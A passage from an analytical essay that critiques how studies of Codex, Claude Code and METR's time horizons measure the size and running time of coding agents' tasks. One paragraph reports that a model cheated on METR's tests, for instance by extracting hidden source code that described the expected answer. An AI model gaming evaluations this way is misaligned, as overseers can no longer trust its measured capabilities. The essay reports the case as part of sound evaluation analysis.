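| All users alike | 2.8-fold | 14-fold |
| The busiest tenth send 44% of requests | 7.3-fold | 19-fold |
| The busiest tenth send 59% of requests | 27-fold | 26-fold |

The second and third rows use a gamma distribution, a standard curve for quantities that are small for most people and very large for a few. If *m* is the average number of requests over the threshold per user, and *k* sets how equal the users are, the share of users with at least one such request is 1 − (1 + *m*/*k*)⁻ᵏ. The second row uses *k* = 0.5 and the third uses *k* = 0.25.

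When use is as unequal as in the last row, the mismatch between the two thresholds disappears, and more requests alone could explain both rises. But the number of requests would have to grow about 26-fold in five months, so a user who sent 20 in December would have sent more than 500 in May. That seems very unlikely for the typical person on a personal plan, so longer requests probably explain a good part of the increase. How much is uncertain, because Johnston and colleagues don't publish the number of requests per user, which would largely settle the question. Requests also aren't independent. Someone in the middle of a large project may send several long ones in a row, which weakens the test in much the same way as unequal use does.

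The mix of users also changed. The number of weekly users grew more than fivefold between January and June, so at most about a fifth of those using Codex at the end of May were already using it at the start of the year. OpenAI writes that users "shifted from short interactions toward more difficult tasks", but the monthly shares mostly compare different people. Newcomers could have lowered the share of users who pass eight hours, if many tried the free plan only twice, or raised it, if many signed up to build an app and passed eight hours on the first day. To show that individuals changed their habits, OpenAI would have to follow people who were already active in December.

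### The first request is usually the largest

Large requests tend to come at the start of a thread. In May, users were more than twice as likely to ask for work that would take a person over an hour in their first turn as in their fourth. Johnston and colleagues conclude that people begin with the broadest part of a job and then ask for narrower refinements. In the billing example, the first request is to replace the currency library throughout the code (6 hours by hand), and the second is to correct a rounding error.

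This explanation is plausible, but the figure for first turns covers every thread, while the figure for fourth turns covers only threads that last that long. If people often hand over a large job in one message, accept the result and close the thread, those jobs raise only the first-turn figure. Some of the difference may therefore come from the kind of thread that lasts, rather than from requests shrinking as a thread goes on. Comparing first and fourth turns only in threads with at least four turns would separate these effects.

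Either way, the number of threads a person starts matters more than the number of messages they send. Someone who opens ten threads with one request each has ten chances to make a large opening request, while someone who sends ten messages in a single thread has only one, because the later turns are usually smaller. The shares over one hour and eight hours could also have risen if people learned during the spring to open a new thread for each job.

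### Split jobs, one-line requests and abandoned ones

If the classifier scores each prompt by itself, whether a developer counts toward the eight-hour share depends on how she divides her work. A developer who sends a nine-hour job as one prompt counts, but one who splits it into nine prompts of about an hour each doesn't. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) describes a study that saw both approaches, in which some participants tried to hand their entire task to the agent, while others worked with it to break the task into subtasks.

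Part of the rise may therefore come from people who stopped dividing their work. A developer who sends the whole job at once hands over no more work than before, but it would still be a change in delegation, because she trusts the agent to plan the steps and gives up eight chances to correct it along the way.

Epoch AI's analysis adds up the estimated hours of work in all the accepted changes that a contributor worked on in a day, so dividing the same job into more or fewer prompts doesn't affect the total. The share of contributor-days with at least 24 hours' worth of work rose from 1.0% in the last quarter of 2025 to 8.2% in the second quarter of 2026 (up to mid-June). The share with at least 12 hours' worth rose from 7.3% to 25.1%. These figures come from 41 people who build Codex, so they are weak evidence about the habits of its ordinary users.

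A one-line request can also exceed eight hours of estimated work. For example, "build me an app where neighbors can lend each other tools" asks for days or weeks of skilled work. Johnston and colleagues list app prototypes and games as separate task types, so they recognize requests for entire programs as part of Codex use. The agent might return a rough demonstration with no user accounts or database, which an experienced person could have built in an afternoon. The classifier's estimate could therefore be four hours or four weeks, depending on what it assumes the finished app would include. A high estimate means the user asked for something ambitious, but they may not have planned the work carefully or received what they asked for.

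An eight-hour request may also run only briefly. A user might ask the agent to convert an entire project to another programming language, then stop it after ten seconds because it opened the wrong folder. She would still count, because the classifier is instructed to estimate the time needed for the request. If she corrected the request and tried twice more, she would count only once. In this respect, a share of users is more reliable than a total of requested hours, which would include the same conversion three times.

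Short replies are harder to score. An agent may lay out a plan and ask whether to continue, and the user answers "yes". Taken alone, that reply requests almost no work, but the plan it approves could take a person days. OpenAI says the classifier has access to transcripts, so it could score the reply as a request for the whole plan. The classifier's published instructions are to estimate the "substantive user request in this Codex conversation", with no rule for cases like this.

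### Anthropic's measure: the price of a session

Anthropic measures the size of Claude Code tasks by having a language model estimate what the work in each session would cost on a freelance marketplace. Anthropic calibrates these estimates against a public set of real job postings. The average estimate rose by 27% between October 2025 and April 2026, which the study's summary rounds to about 25%.

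A 27% rise in the average is compatible with a twelvefold rise in the share of users who send very long requests, because an average changes little when a few more requests are very long. Suppose that each user sends 21 requests a month. At first, 0.1% of all requests would take a person 20 hours and the rest would take one hour. Later, 1.4% would take 20 hours. The share of users with at least one request over eight hours rises from 2.1% to 25.6%, as in the Codex data. The average request grows by only 24%, from 1.02 to 1.27 hours, and the typical request still takes one hour.

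Anthropic's average avoids two of the problems with the Codex shares. It doesn't automatically rise when each person starts more sessions of the same kind, and a job split into nine prompts within one session gets a single price. It also comes from a much larger sample. But it gives more weight to heavy users, who contribute more sessions, and it doesn't show how many people ever hand over a full day's work.

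The estimated value rose by about 43% in sessions that built something new, 34% in those that deployed or ran software, and 32% in those that fixed something broken. The overall increase therefore wasn't only due to a shift toward more expensive kinds of work. A 27% higher price still doesn't mean that the work would take 27% longer, because an hour of security work costs more than an hour of data entry.

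Anthropic warns against reading the dollar amounts literally, because the match between a session and a job posting is loose and freelance rates differ from salaries. It relies instead on comparisons over time, since an error that affects every month equally cancels out. The comparisons could still be skewed by an error that changes from month to month. For example, if newer models write longer reports and more code for the same request, the classifier might overvalue the task because of the extra material.

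## How a model estimates human working time, and how accurate it is

The one-hour and eight-hour figures in the Codex study depend on gpt-5-mini's estimates of the hands-on time "an experienced human" would need without AI. Johnston and colleagues tell the model to exclude waiting, builds, approvals and the agent's running time, and to ignore instructions that come from the software rather than the user. If a conversation contains no real request, the estimate is zero.

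### Who the "experienced human" is

The instructions don't specify what kind of experience the person has. In the billing example, an experienced developer who wrote the original code might replace the currency library in two hours, while one with fifteen years of experience who has never opened the project might spend the first day reading the code. For a contract or a slide deck, the model also has to assume a profession for the person.

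Other researchers are more specific about whose time to estimate, but they don't agree. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) specifies a competent professional with the necessary skills, tools and background information. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) specifies an experienced engineer with full context, and Epoch AI tells its models to add no time for learning the codebase. In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) choose someone between a first-time contributor and the original author. They also note that METR's time horizon is based on the working times of people who know the field but have no context for the particular task. Without guidance, gpt-5-mini could estimate the time for any of these people, and for a different one on each request.

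Small changes in the prompt's wording seem to have little effect on the estimates. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, found that replacing "a skilled human professional" with "a human expert" changed estimates by about 3%, while swapping "complete" and "finish" changed them by 7% to 11%. Anthropic compared estimates from differently worded prompts and found correlations of 0.89 to 0.93. But neither source describes varying how well the person knows the project, which probably matters much more in a large codebase.

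A model may also estimate something slightly different from what it was instructed to, such as how long the task took the first person who did it. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked how long a skilled human would need to re-create LuaJIT, a compiler for the programming language Lua, Anthropic's Fable 5 estimated 240,000 minutes and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol estimated 250,000, both about two years of full-time work. When estimating human time, the models occasionally named the person who had first done the task. If a Codex user asks for a copy of a well-known app, gpt-5-mini might similarly base its estimate on how long the original took to develop, even if the user wants only a simple version.

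### The request, or also the agent's work?

Johnston and colleagues write in their main text that the model analyzes users' queries, but its instructions refer to a conversation and a transcript. The instructions also tell it to ignore the AI's running time, which would make little sense if it received only the user's message. The model therefore probably receives at least some of the agent's work.

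The model seems to estimate each request separately. First turns in a thread are more than twice as likely as fourth turns to get an estimate of over an hour. If the model scored the whole conversation each time, the fourth turn would usually get an estimate at least as high as the first.

Seeing the agent's work should help the model estimate how long vague requests would take a person. "Make the tests pass" could mean a five-minute fix or three days of repairs, and the agent's changes show which. But the agent's output can mislead the model. If the agent writes 2,000 lines where an experienced person would write 200, the estimate may be based on the 2,000. METR tells its model to ignore bugs that the agent introduced and then fixed, and to estimate the time needed to reach a design rather than to write the agent's long planning documents. Epoch AI tells its models that line count is a weak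 signal of effort. The Codex instructions include no such guidance.

### The Codeforces test

Johnston and colleagues tested gpt-5-mini's time estimates on 1,000 random problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site. The estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with the mean of the five fastest solving times and 0.69 with the site's difficulty score. They were generally longer than the solving times. The researchers conclude that the model can distinguish simple tasks from complicated ones.

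The test supports that conclusion, but counting users over a threshold also requires the estimated hours to be accurate. Suppose three tasks take 1, 3 and 9 hours, and a model estimates 3, 9 and 27. The correlation is 1 because every estimate is three times the true value, but the model puts two tasks over eight hours when only one takes that long. Correlation measures how well the estimates track differences between tasks. It doesn't measure *calibration*, which is whether tasks estimated at eight hours take about eight hours.

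The comparison with the fastest solvers also can't show whether the model's estimates are well calibrated. These solvers are mostly competitive programmers, which Johnston and colleagues think partly explains the gap. If an ordinary experienced programmer takes three times as long as the five fastest contestants, estimates that are three times too long for the contestants are correct for that programmer.

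Contest problems are also a poor substitute for a day's work in a real codebase. A Codeforces round usually lasts two or three hours, so the fastest solving times are far below the eight-hour threshold. The problem statement contains everything a contestant needs, whereas how long the billing change takes depends on code the request doesn't describe. Codeforces problems and their difficulty scores are also public, so gpt-5-mini may have learned from some of them in training, which it can't have done with a private request.

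### Tests on real software work

Anthropic ran a test much closer to ordinary work, using 1,000 tasks from open-source projects that track their work in JIRA, a task-management program. Developers had estimated how long each task would take and later recorded how long it took. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made its own estimates from only the title and description.

| Who estimated | Rank correlation with recorded time | Correlation on a log scale |
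|---|---|---|
| The projects' developers | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, given ten example tasks with their times | 0.39 | 0.48 |

The rank correlation uses only the order of the tasks. The log-scale correlation measures how closely the logarithms of the estimates and recorded times fit a straight line, so the gap between one hour and two counts as much as the gap between four and eight.

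Anthropic calls Claude's estimates only slightly worse than the developers', which is fair for ranking tasks by length. The gap is wider on the log scale, where the developers' estimates account for about 45% of the variation in recorded times and Claude's for about 21% (the squared correlations). The developers knew the code and had seen how long similar tasks took, yet their estimates left more than half of the variation unexplained. Their correlation may also be slightly inflated, because someone who estimated four hours and spent three and a half might record four.

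These results don't transfer directly to gpt-5-mini, because it is a different model and a conversation with an agent usually contains more information than a task's title and description. Anthropic says it has no real-world data for checking Claude's estimates on actual conversations.

Claude also overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones. A standard way to describe this *compression* is to fit a line on the log scale:

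log(estimate) = α + β × log(true time)

A β of 1 means the estimates grow in proportion to the true times, though all of them may be too high or too low, while a β of 0 means the model gives roughly the same estimate for every task. Suppose a model estimates one-hour tasks correctly but has a β of 0.75. It would estimate about 21 minutes for a 15-minute task and eight hours for a 16-hour task. If it also doubled all its estimates, the two errors would nearly cancel around the eight-hour mark, where tasks of about 6.3 hours would get an estimate of eight.

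gpt-5-mini's estimates run long on Codeforces problems, but that doesn't show they also run long near the eight-hour threshold. The model could overestimate a 20-minute puzzle and underestimate a two-day migration. If it does, the published share of users over eight hours may be too low.

Liu, Gala and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues that people had sorted into four time bands, from under 15 minutes to over four hours. The models' estimates were also compressed into too narrow a range and separated the longer bands poorly, even though the prompts included reference points for calibration. On Cybench, a set of hacking-contest challenges, the same two models ordered the tasks correctly but consistently overestimated the times. The recorded times came from the first people to solve each challenge, so the estimates were again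 compared with the times of unusually fast people.

An accurate average can hide this problem. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to predict their own running time on programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 predicted an average of 99 minutes and took 85. But β was only 0.24, because the model predicted around an hour and a half almost regardless of the task. Its average was close because its runs happened to last about that long. GPT-5.5 made similar predictions, but its runs averaged only 17.5 minutes. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, also found that models overestimated their own running time, by four to seven times. These errors don't measure gpt-5-mini's accuracy, because predicting an agent's speed is a different problem from estimating human work, but they show why an average alone is weak evidence of calibration.

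### Agreement with people and between models

METR compared GPT-5's estimates of human working time with 34 human estimates for work done with Claude Code. Four employees estimated 26 of their own sessions, and another estimated eight from the code changes and task descriptions. GPT-5's estimates were typically within a factor of two to three of the human ones, and the correlation between them was 0.83 on a log scale.

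METR compares this with the 0.67 that developers achieved in Anthropic's test, but that test measured how well they predicted recorded working time. GPT-5's figure measures only agreement with another estimate, and a person and a model can both misjudge a task in the same direction.

In most of the 34 cases, GPT-5's estimate was longer than the human estimate. METR suggests several reasons. Employees specialize, so they do their own tasks faster than a generic experienced engineer would. The model tends to count a task as successful if the user leaves without complaining, and it can't detect when a later session undoes the work. Agents also split jobs into small steps that a person would skip. Undetected failures affect the Codex study less, because gpt-5-mini estimates the human time for the requested work, whether or not the agent completes it.

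Different models give quite different estimates of how long the same code change would take a person. Epoch AI had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro estimate the hours for thousands of changes. For the median change, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest, so one model might estimate eight hours and another a little over three. The correlations between the models' estimates were 0.95 to 0.98 on a log scale, so all three would identify the same changes as large. But the share of changes estimated to take more than eight hours would vary greatly by model.

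### How rare errors add up

One high estimate is enough to count a user, so even a very accurate model can miscount many people. As an invented example, suppose gpt-5-mini wrongly puts 0.3% of short requests over eight hours. A user who sends 100 short requests in a month then has this chance of being counted:

1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰ ≈ 26%

With 20 short requests the chance is about 6%. Underestimates don't cancel this out, because a single request estimated above the threshold is enough to count the user. An underestimate matters only if the user has no other request over the threshold.

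Long requests are also rare, so false positives make up a larger share of the requests the model labels as long. Suppose that 50 of 10,000 requests need more than eight hours and the model labels 40 of them correctly. If it also mislabels 0.3% of the other requests as long, it adds about 30 false positives. More than 99% of all its labels are then correct, but over 40% of the requests it labels as long need eight hours or less.

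The chance of an error depends on the task's true length. The next table assumes that the estimates have no overall bias and that their errors follow a bell curve on a log scale. The middle column assumes that about two-thirds of estimates fall within a factor of two of the true time, and the last column widens that to a factor of three.

| True time | Chance of an estimate over 8 hours, typical error of 2× | Chance of an estimate over 8 hours, typical error of 3× |
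|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 0.003% | 0.6% |
| 1 hour | 0.1% | 3% |
| 2 hours | 2% | 10% |
| 4 hours | 16% | 26% |
| 16 hours | 84% | 74% |

Requests for half a day's work therefore cause more misclassification than very short ones. If estimates are typically off by a factor of two, someone who asks for five four-hour jobs in a month has a 58% chance of being wrongly counted as an eight-hour user. That person does delegate large tasks, but none that would fill a working day.

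In December, only 2.1% of users had a request that the model estimated at more than eight hours, including any counted by mistake. This limits how common false positives can be. If each user sent 20 requests, the model can have wrongly put at most about 0.1% of requests over the threshold. At that rate, even if each user sent 100 requests in May, the model would have wrongly counted only about 10% of users, compared with the 25.6% reported. But the error rate may have risen by May, because more people were sending requests in the range where errors are common.

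### Which errors could create a false trend

As with Anthropic's session prices, a constant error in the estimates doesn't by itself create an upward trend. If gpt-5-mini always estimates twice the true time, the eight-hour threshold is really a four-hour threshold, but growth in the share of users above it still means that larger requests became more common.

But even a constant error can change how large the rise looks, because the growth rate depends heavily on the threshold. The share over one hour doubled between December and May, while the share over eight hours grew twelvefold. If the estimates are twice as long as they should be, the true eight-hour share is smaller than reported but may have grown faster.

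Errors in the estimates can create a false trend only if each user makes more requests, which gives the same error rate more chances to count someone wrongly, or if the error changes over time. Johnston and colleagues name only gpt-5-mini as their estimator, so a change of estimator presumably didn't cause the rise. But the conversations gpt-5-mini analyzed changed, because OpenAI released new agent models during those months. Any extra material those models produced could have inflated gpt-5-mini's estimates, just as it could inflate Anthropic's prices.

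The evidence on whether extra material lengthens estimates is mixed. Epoch AI had its models re-estimate the working time for 20 code changes with the full code and tools for reading files, and the median estimate stayed the same. But Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that GPT-5.6 Sol predicted longer running times for itself when it had more information about a task. Neither test made the comparison that matters here, between estimates based on older and newer agents' conversations for the same request.

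The kinds of work also changed, as non-developers joined faster than developers. The tests that use real work cover only software, so they don't show whether gpt-5-mini overestimates the time for reports and slide decks more than for code. If it does, an influx of office workers would raise the share of users over eight hours even if nobody asked for larger tasks. The model may also underestimate a large task if the user puts a detailed plan in a file and the conversation shows only a short request to carry it out.

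A rough calculation shows how much the estimates would have had to drift for the December requests to produce the May figures. It assumes that users' longest requests in December followed a lognormal curve, a common shape for durations, that passes through the two published shares. The estimates would have had to become about three times longer to match the one-hour share in May and nearly six times longer to match the eight-hour share. That much drift in five months seems unlikely. But a doubling would have raised the eight-hour share from 2.1% to about 7%, so moderate drift could account for a noticeable part of the reported increase.

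### Checks that would make the estimates trustworthy

The most direct check is to time people doing real tasks without AI. Many of the tasks should take between four and sixteen hours, because an error in that range is most likely to move a task across the eight-hour threshold. Some people should know the codebase and others should be new to it, which would show how much the definition of "experienced" matters. Fifty tasks averaging ten hours would take 500 hours of skilled work, which is expensive for an academic group but affordable for OpenAI.

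An easier first step would be to run the published instructions on tasks that already have human times, such as the JIRA tasks in Anthropic's test and the 170 tasks in METR's time-horizon data. These would test gpt-5-mini on work much closer to Codex requests than contest problems are, though they wouldn't test how it handles a long conversation with an agent.

OpenAI could also have several models score the same sample and publish the share that each model puts over each threshold. If every model's estimates showed a large rise between December and May, the trend would depend much less on the quirks of gpt-5-mini. The hours could still be wrong, since models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes.

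Liu, Gala and colleagues estimate human working time from which AI models succeed or fail at each task, rather than by asking a model for a time. They use these results to give each task a difficulty score, then convert the score into hours using METR's human times. On the Cybench challenges, 92.3% of their estimates fell between half and twice the recorded human time. But the method needs a clear test of success and many models attempting the same task, so it would be hard to apply to private Codex requests.

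Publishing the error rates at each threshold would let readers correct the figures. If *f* is the share of shorter requests that the model wrongly puts over eight hours, and *s* is the share of truly long requests that it recognizes, then:

true share of requests = (measured share − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

In the earlier invented example, the measured share is 0.7%, *f* is 0.3% and *s* is 80%, which gives the correct share of 0.5%. OpenAI would need separate error rates for December and May, because the mix of requests changed. To correct the share of users, it would also need to know how many requests each person sent.

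OpenAI could test for drift without timing anyone. It could rerun a sample of December's requests, with the same starting files, on the agent people were using in May, then have gpt-5-mini score the original and rerun conversations. Since the requests would be identical, any systematically higher estimates for the original conversations would come from the newer agent's output.

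## Running time: how long agents work without a person

On 11 June 2026, the median OpenAI employee had Codex running for 2.5 hours. Around that time, an employee at the 99th percentile averaged about 71 hours of Codex running time a day. Those figures are totals for a person's whole day, whereas a typical single turn with a coding agent lasts about a minute or less in every large log that times single turns. All these figures measure clock time, unlike the one-hour and eight-hour shares, which use estimated human hours.

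### How the Codex study adds up a day

Johnston and colleagues add up the time each exchange between the agent's program and the model took. They also count pauses of up to 30 minutes between exchanges, for instance while a test runs, but drop longer ones because these often mean the agent was waiting for its user. A person's daily total is the sum of the running times of all the turns she started that day, including turns that overlapped. The total excludes batch jobs, which a script starts.

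Under these rules, a turn that runs from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m. adds all eight hours to the day it started. If an agent waits 20 minutes for its user to approve a command, the wait may count as work, but a 45-minute wait for a slow test does not. The totals are best read as the time agents had a task in progress.

Because the hours of agents running at the same time are added together, a total of 71 hours in a day could come from about three agents working around the clock or about nine working for eight hours each. The second pattern is plausible at OpenAI, where more than a quarter of users had at least five agents running at once at some point that week.

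The 99th percentile rose by nearly 88% from 7 April, so it must have been about 38 hours on that date. People lower in the distribution added fewer hours, but their totals grew by a larger percentage. If this was also true of the median employee, their total was below about 1 hour 20 minutes in early April.

Daily running time is much lower outside OpenAI, where the median user runs Codex only occasionally during the day. At the 99th percentile, running time grew by roughly 25% among organizational users and about 50% among individual users over the study period. Johnston and colleagues count an account only on days it was active, so someone who uses Codex only on Fridays appears only in Friday's figures. The typical user's daily average over a whole week is even lower.

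### Most turns are short

Four sets of logs give the length of single turns:

| Logs | Median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile | 99.9th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic), to early 2026 | 45 seconds | – | – | about 42 minutes | – |
| Claude Code (Jellyfish Research), spring 2026 | 1 minute | – | 27 minutes | 94 minutes | – |
| GitHub Copilot (Liu and colleagues), June 2026 | 63 seconds | 6.5 minutes | – | – | 6.6 minutes |
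| Claude Code and Codex (*TraceLab*), September 2025 to June 2026 | 38 seconds | 6.4 minutes | 44 minutes | – | 4.3 minutes |

The agreement between Copilot and *TraceLab* is striking because Copilot's data cover millions of people, while *TraceLab* covers 43 developers, mostly at the University of Washington, who recorded their own work. Jellyfish's median is weaker supporting evidence than it seems, because its formula counts from the first active minute to the last and then adds one, so it can't produce a value below one minute.

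The Copilot figures may also be based on averages of the turns within each session, rather than on single turns. Liu and colleagues plot turn length as a distribution over sessions, and they give the median number of model calls per turn as 4.5 in one place and 3 in another. Averaging would affect the exact numbers more than the general pattern.

The Copilot mean is more puzzling, because it is higher than the 90th percentile. Liu and colleagues also put the 75th percentile at 163 seconds, so the shortest 90% can contribute at most this much to the mean:

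0.50 × 63 + 0.25 × 163 + 0.15 × 392 ≈ 131 seconds

Turns last 396 seconds on average. The shortest 90% of turns contribute at most 131 seconds to that mean, so the longest 10% contribute at least 265. The longest 10% therefore account for at least two-thirds of total running time and last at least 44 minutes on average. In Anthropic's data, only about one turn in a thousand lasts 44 minutes or more.

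Typical turns in Copilot and Claude Code are similar in length, so it seems unlikely that Copilot's users are much more ambitious. Copilot's mean could be higher because a few turns were left open for a very long time. If 3 turns in 1,000 stayed open for 24 hours, perhaps because the agent needed a permission that nobody gave, they alone would add about 260 seconds to the mean. The mean of 6.6 minutes is therefore a poor guide to how long Copilot usually works.

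The mean turn length is still the right figure for estimating daily running time. At *TraceLab*'s mean of 4.3 minutes, 2.5 hours takes about 35 turns, which a busy employee could easily start in a day, and 71 hours takes nearly 1,000. Hardly anyone types 1,000 requests in a day, so OpenAI's heaviest users must be starting much longer turns or have set up agents that start new turns by themselves.

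Session length can overstate how long an agent works. The average *TraceLab* session stayed open for 8.2 hours, but the model generated text for 16 minutes and tools ran for about 24 minutes. Most of the remaining time passed between requests.

### The longest turns, and the effect of new users

Anthropic measures change in turn length at the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds. That percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was about as stable.

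The median could have stayed stable even if people changed how they worked. Claude Code was gaining users quickly, and Anthropic notes that new users are less likely to give the agent full autonomy. Experienced users could have been handing over longer jobs each month while new users' short requests held the median down. Anthropic could check this by tracking the people who were already using the tool in October.

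The 99.9th percentile fell somewhat after mid-January, and Anthropic offers two explanations. One is that the number of users doubled between January and mid-February. New users with shorter turns can lower the percentile even if existing users change nothing. Suppose existing users send a million turns, of which 1,000 last longer than 45 minutes, and new users send another million, all short. Only one turn in 2,000 now exceeds 45 minutes, and the new 99.9th percentile equals the old 99.8th.

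How far the figure falls depends on how quickly turns become rarer as they get longer. In Jellyfish's data, turn length grows about 3.5-fold between the 99th and the 99.9th percentile. If Claude Code's turns followed the same curve, the newcomers in this example would lower the figure from 45 minutes to about 31. The actual figure when Anthropic published was about 42 minutes, so newcomers alone could more than account for the decline. The actual decline was presumably smaller because some newcomers also ran long turns, or because they sent fewer requests than existing users.

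Anthropic's other explanation is that people had brought hobby projects to Claude Code over the holidays, then went back to more tightly defined tasks at work. The Copilot logs give this some independent support. Weekend sessions were fewer but averaged about 27 to 33 model calls, compared with 22 to 28 on weekdays, and each turn also involved more calls. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers take on more ambitious tasks when nobody interrupts them.

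### Why turns get longer or shorter

A turn's length is roughly the time the model spends writing plus the time it spends waiting for tools:

turn length ≈ *N* / *v* + *W*

Here *N* is the number of output tokens, *v* is the model's speed in tokens per second and *W* is the waiting time. A harder task usually raises *N* and *W*, but a turn also takes longer if the model is slower or the agent repeats steps without making progress.

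In *TraceLab*, Claude Code produced about 47 tokens per second and Codex about 34, counting the delay before the first token. At those speeds, 10,000 tokens take 3.6 minutes in Claude Code and 4.9 minutes in Codex. Models also differ in how long they work before they stop. In Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's tests, Claude Opus 4.8's runs lasted nearly five times as long as GPT-5.5's.

Faster models shorten turns even when people ask for the same work. Anthropic's Fast Mode for Claude Opus 4.6 generates text 2.5 times as fast as the regular version. Generation took up 41% of response time in *TraceLab*, so that speed-up would cut the mean request from 4.3 minutes to about 3.2. Short requests would shrink proportionally more, because most of them involve little waiting for tools. An agent can also finish sooner by giving parts of the job to several helper agents at once, which fits more work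 into a shorter turn.

Waiting matters most in the longest turns. In *TraceLab*, tool calls longer than a minute made up 4% of calls but 85% of all tool time. About three-quarters of the measured tool time in Codex went to a single tool, which the agent uses to wait for a running command or interrupt it.

Jellyfish found similar cases in a small sample of its longest runs. One agent ran for over three hours because it was waiting for a project's automated build and tests. Another ran every ten minutes, checked something and produced no output. Under the Codex rules, an agent like that could count as working all day, since no pause reaches 30 minutes, and three of them would produce a 71-hour total with almost no work done. There is no evidence that OpenAI's heaviest users do this, but the daily totals can't rule it out.

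Failures also lengthen turns. Tools failed in 9% of Copilot turns, and the retries that followed increased computation by a factor of up to four. Anthropic had Claude sort people's reasons for interrupting Claude Code, and 17% of the interruptions were because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much.

Some long turns are productive. In Jellyfish's data, the longest 0.1% of turns produced an average of 0.40 commits each, compared with 0.02 for turns below the 90th percentile in length. But an average of 0.40 means that at least 60% of those longest turns produced no commit. Some of them may have been research or testing, which needn't end in a commit, and in others the agent was probably stuck.

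### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of how much an agent can do by itself is METR's time horizon, which is in human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the group updates as it tests new models, explains the calculation. METR pays skilled people to do most of its tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is:

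*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

The 50% horizon is *h*, because the chance of success *p* is one half when the task length *t* equals *h*. The exponent *b* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The chance of success is 80% when *t* equals *h* × (1/4)^(1/*b*). If *b* is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of 4 hours.

A model's 50% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds about half the time on average, but its success rate can vary widely between tasks of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knows which of these groups her task belongs to can do much better than the average.

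According to METR, the horizon measures how difficult a task is, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. People often mistake the horizon for running time. Jellyfish, for example, uses METR's finding that the length of tasks AI can do keeps doubling to predict that agents will "run for as long as 4 hours on a single task" by the end of 2026.

#### The latest figures and their limits

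Anthropic compares its own turn data with the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly 5 hours. The technology writer Ramez Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the 80% horizon had reached 4 hours by early 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview. In May, METR added an early version of that model to its chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because its test suite has too few tasks that long.

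In June, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon and found that the result depended heavily on how it treated cheating. The estimate is higher if METR counts runs with cheating as successes than if it counts them as failures. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with its standard agent program. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication.

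METR's newest results, published on 20 November, appear in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The tests now include far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at work that needs judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

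Higher published figures are extrapolations. Naam cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Todd derived it from Anthropic's internal index of model capability, not from timed tasks of that length.

Even within the reliable range, the same proportional increase in time horizon can represent different amounts of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes a person. Among tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are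 tenfold increases.

METR also times people who are new to the project. Its tasks are cleaner than most paid work because they are self-contained, their instructions define success, and a program can check the result.

### Do people give agents less autonomy than they could handle?

Anthropic argues that models could work autonomously for longer than they do in practice, and calls the difference a "deployment overhang". It notes that the longest turns grew smoothly across model releases and are much shorter than METR's time horizon. It also cites results from its own staff.

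#### Smooth growth

Anthropic suggests that turns grew longer partly because experienced users came to trust the tool and tried more ambitious tasks, and partly because the product itself improved. If better models were the only reason, it would expect turn length to jump with each release, but it saw no such jumps.

Anthropic also takes the smooth growth as a sign that existing models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. The lack of jumps is decent evidence that new models weren't the whole cause, but much weaker evidence of unused autonomy. Product improvements can make an agent more capable without a new model, in which case longer turns would reflect new abilities rather than unused ones. People may also need weeks to find out what a new model is good for, so a sudden gain in ability could appear as a gradual rise in turn length. The three months also include only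 a few releases.

Jellyfish's data from later in 2026 look less smooth. With Claude Opus 4.6, the 99.9th percentile of running time held steady at 70 to 100 minutes. With Opus 4.7, it started lower, rose past 150 minutes while people were first trying the model, and settled near 90 by late April. Because 90 minutes is within Opus 4.6's range, the new model's lasting effect on running time looks close to zero, although Jellyfish concludes that new models are extending how long agents can run. A few enthusiasts may have caused the spike, because a 99.9th percentile is very noisy when few people use a model.

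#### Short turns and long horizons

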